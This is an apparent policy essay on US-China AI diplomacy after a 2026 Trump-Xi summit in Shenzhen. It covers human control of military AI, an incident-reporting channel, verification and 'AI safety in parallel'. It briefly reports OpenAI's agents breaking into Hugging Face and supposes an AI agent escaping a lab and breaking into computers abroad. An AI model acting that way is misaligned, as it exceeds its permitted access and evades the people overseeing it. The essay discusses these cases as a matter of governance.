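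The main news from Shenzhen came from Bessent, who said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's account reports only Xi's more general call to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and does not mention military action. The new promise would extend a November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

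According to the Russian state agency Sputnik, Trump went further on 20 November and told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up joint AI safety rules. The day before, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had reported nearly the opposite. Both reports can be right if Trump wants bilateral rules but not a global system. Neither government has announced what the rules would contain.

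It helps to separate talking, notifying and limiting:

| Agreement | Kind | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Talking | Any duty to act on what officials learn |
| Channel for AI incidents | Notifying | A public definition of an incident, named staff, a duty to use it |
| Human involvement in major military action, as Bessent describes it | Limiting one use of AI | A published text, a definition of "major", a way to check |

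Nothing on this list would delay a training run. In MIRI's six-stage sketch, the Shenzhen promise resembles part of the first stage, a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI, and the channel resembles part of the second. But those two stages also include chip tracking, notice of large training runs, and yearly exchanges of reports on the most consequential systems, and Washington and Beijing have announced none of these.

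### Are both governments afraid?

The people who build AI are more alarmed than they were a year ago. In July, more than 1,300 of them signed the letter calling for work on pacing. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest, another estimated a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, and Sam Altman slowed OpenAI's development (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). The day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have permanent seats.

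Xi has expressed concern more consistently than Trump. In Washington he proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua. He repeated the point about control in Shenzhen. But China gives up little by making these statements, and Xi doesn't propose a limit on training in either account. In the English summary of the Shenzhen meeting (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)), AI comes after trade, drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud.

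Trump told reporters in Ireland in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins," and played down the need to slow development. At the White House later that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to China's account of the same meeting, he said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. He may well believe both that the United States should keep its lead and that it should cooperate more with China.

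Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. A leader who accepted the 10% estimate could still choose to race, as in the earlier worked example, where two equal states with a 10% risk faced a prisoner's dilemma.

So this condition is partly met. The present mood looks more like 1946, when the public feared atomic war more than the leaders did, than like the months after the Cuban missile crisis.

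### How equal are the two sides?

The United States leads China by much more in compute than in models. An agreement that fixed each side's share of the world's chips would therefore preserve a large American advantage, while one that stopped both sides at the same level of capability would preserve a small one.

Both governments may also expect to gain by waiting. Bessent said in November that the Nvidia H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies were ordering few because China was building its own chip industry. He said that industry was "probably many years behind". If he believes this, he has little reason to offer China a freeze now, and Beijing has little reason to accept one if it expects its chipmakers to catch up sooner.

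The condition is not met for a cap on compute. It matters less for a promise like the one in Shenzhen, under which both armies take on the same obligations however many chips they have.

### Could either side check?

An outsider can't easily tell whether an officer approved a strike or merely watched an AI system carry it out. Bessent's term "major military actions" is open to dispute even when the facts are clear. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the promise will work.

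The incident channel depends on honest reporting. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but that the White House did not define "incident" when it announced the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says that what each side would have to tell the other is also unclear.

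If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory, a prompt warning from Beijing would give American companies time to protect themselves, but it would also reveal what the agent could do and embarrass the laboratory. Washington might cite the incident when it next tightened chip controls. Beijing would therefore be tempted to wait and see whether anyone noticed. An American president would face the same temptation if the agent came from an American company.

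Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification that lists the kinds of facilities it covers and the facts a state must report. A similar convention for AI could start with agents that break into computers abroad. Victims can often discover these incidents themselves, so a government that kept quiet would risk exposure.

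Each government also needs to hear about incidents from its own companies. The state laws in California and New York require some of this reporting. China already makes companies register and test their models, Sheehan writes, so its regulators have rules to build on.

Current methods can check declarations of large data centres, but not a ceiling on training while those data centres keep running. The tools for checking limits on training are still prototypes, and neither government has announced that it will help the other test them. The planned exchange of testing methods could be a start, because if both governments measure a dangerous AI ability in the same way, they can argue about the result instead of the test.

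### Is there support at home?

The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in Transformer, judges that AI decided few races. But candidates backed by groups that favour AI safety did well, those backed by the industry did poorly, and strong AI legislation became much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

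Congress can do more for the first steps of a staged plan than for the last. It can require audits, pay for research on verification and hold hearings on AI incidents, but it cannot make a president negotiate with China. A treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, and therefore Republican votes. Trump could make a less formal agreement himself, but his successor could easily drop it. The new Congress may also want tighter chip controls, which would please voters who fear China and make an agreement harder to reach.

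The US administration has set its own limit on what talks may lead to. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

Xi does not need the approval of a body like the US Senate to commit China to an agreement. Sheehan writes that over four years China has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations without dramatically slowing innovation. That record shows that Beijing can make its companies obey, but not that it would tell them to stop improving their best models. The early rules mostly controlled information, which the Communist Party wanted for its own reasons. After the Beijing summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation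 with the United States "promising". It is a state university, so officials probably don't object to that view, but it doesn't speak for them.

American support for domestic AI rules is stronger than it was a year ago. Support for an agreement with China is untested in Congress and weak in the White House. Chinese support for an agreement depends largely on the country's leader, who has not said what he would give up.

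### Would an agreement leave both sides secure?

The two governments describe security in conflicting ways. Bessent said that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Xi said in Washington that the two countries should each develop their own strengths instead of guarding against one another. This was probably another criticism of chip controls. The latest American controls took effect on 19 November, the day the two men met in Shenzhen.

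Beijing is also suspicious of American proposals that put safety first. China's commerce ministry has called Amodei's plan a Cold War script. The charge has some basis, since democracies would coordinate first under the plan, and Amodei's company campaigns for tighter chip controls. But the ministry was rejecting a plan that treats China as the danger, so its reaction is poor evidence of how Beijing would answer an offer that bound both countries equally.

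A ceiling on frontier training would be hard to reconcile with both countries' views of security. China would be formally accepting second place if the chip controls stayed, while the United States would lose its main means of holding China back if they were lifted, and would have to trust inspectors instead.

The Shenzhen promise avoids this problem. Bessent himself said it had nothing to do with competition. Both armies can keep using AI to find targets, plan operations and defend networks, as long as a human takes part in the decision to launch a major attack. The 1963 test ban similarly let the United States and the Soviet Union keep testing underground.

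Negotiators could look for other promises of this kind. A ban on AI-driven attacks on hospitals and power grids, which MIRI puts in its first stage, would require a law-abiding government to give up little, though the two sides would first have to get past Bessent's accusation about Chinese models. A rule that people must approve each major step in developing a more capable model would fit Xi's statements on human control. But it would also limit the automated research that American companies value most, so Washington might be the first to object.

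This last condition is met for narrow promises about the use of AI, but not for limits on how capable AI may become. In the nuclear cases, this condition had the fewest exceptions.

### "AI safety in parallel"

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He proposes what he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would keep developing AI but also reduce the risks at home, because doing so serves its own security whatever the other does. The two would then share what they can about new threats, ways of detecting dangerous abilities, and safeguards.

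Some of this sharing would happen in the government dialogue, and the less sensitive part in unofficial meetings of experts. Sheehan thinks each side has something to teach the other. American researchers have worked on frontier model safety for longer, while Chinese officials have more practice writing and revising rules, including recent ones on companion chatbots and AI agents.

Safety research can also help a rival build better AI, since a test for a dangerous ability may give clues about how to produce it. Sheehan would weigh how much each technique improves safety against how much it adds to capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. If technical details are too risky to share, officials can discuss their general approach to testing.

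Sheehan doesn't ask either side to trust the other's promises. If Chinese officials claim to take a danger seriously, American experts can ask how they test for it, and they can often tell from the answers whether anyone has thought hard about it. Without such contact, each government is likely to assume that the other is ignoring safety to win. In a stag hunt, that assumption is enough to keep both racing, so finding out whether it is true would be valuable.

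### Is it a stage towards agreement or a substitute?

Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus and accepts that his approach "might well prove insufficient". But the approach could still help prepare for one. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty needs tests that both governments trust, and Finke's relaxation conditions need an accepted measure of safety progress. Officials who have compared testing methods for two years could write those tests or that measure much faster than officials who have never met.

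Dialogue on AI safety could also take the place of an agreement. Better safeguards make accidents less likely, which is good in itself, but several supporters of a treaty expect that only an alarming accident would create the will for one. Leaders can also point to the dialogue when voters ask what they are doing about AI. Past talks have had mixed results. American and Soviet experts met in 1958 to study how to detect nuclear tests, and a partial ban followed five years later. But the five main nuclear powers have held talks for more than 15 years without agreeing on any joint limits.

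Sheehan's approach and a treaty diverge over chips. He insists that the dialogue must not become a way for China to trade safety measures for looser export controls, because a country that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly. This argument is convincing for research and testing, which depend on people who want to find the problems, but less so for a ceiling on training. If inspectors can confirm that a data centre is keeping to the limit, it hardly matters whether its government agreed because it feared AI or because it wanted better chips.

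A treaty limiting AI training would probably have to address chip controls, since easing them is one of the few things Washington can offer that Beijing wants. Handling chip controls in a separate negotiation, as Sheehan might suggest, would be sensible but probably difficult, because Bessent and He Lifeng run the AI dialogue inside the trade talks, which exist for trading concessions of this kind.

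Parallel action doesn't prevent an uneven slowdown either, because it doesn't oblige China to slow down when American companies do. It can therefore support the early measures in a staged plan indefinitely, but not a long limit on frontier training.

Under current American policy, "AI safety in parallel" is closer to a substitute than a stage, because the administration wants talks that stop short of governance. It would begin to look like a stage if the two governments notified each other of large training runs or tested verification equipment together. A smaller sign would be a public definition of the incidents they have promised to report. According to Xinhua's list of the September results, each leader intends to attend the summit the other hosts, so Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 in Miami in December.
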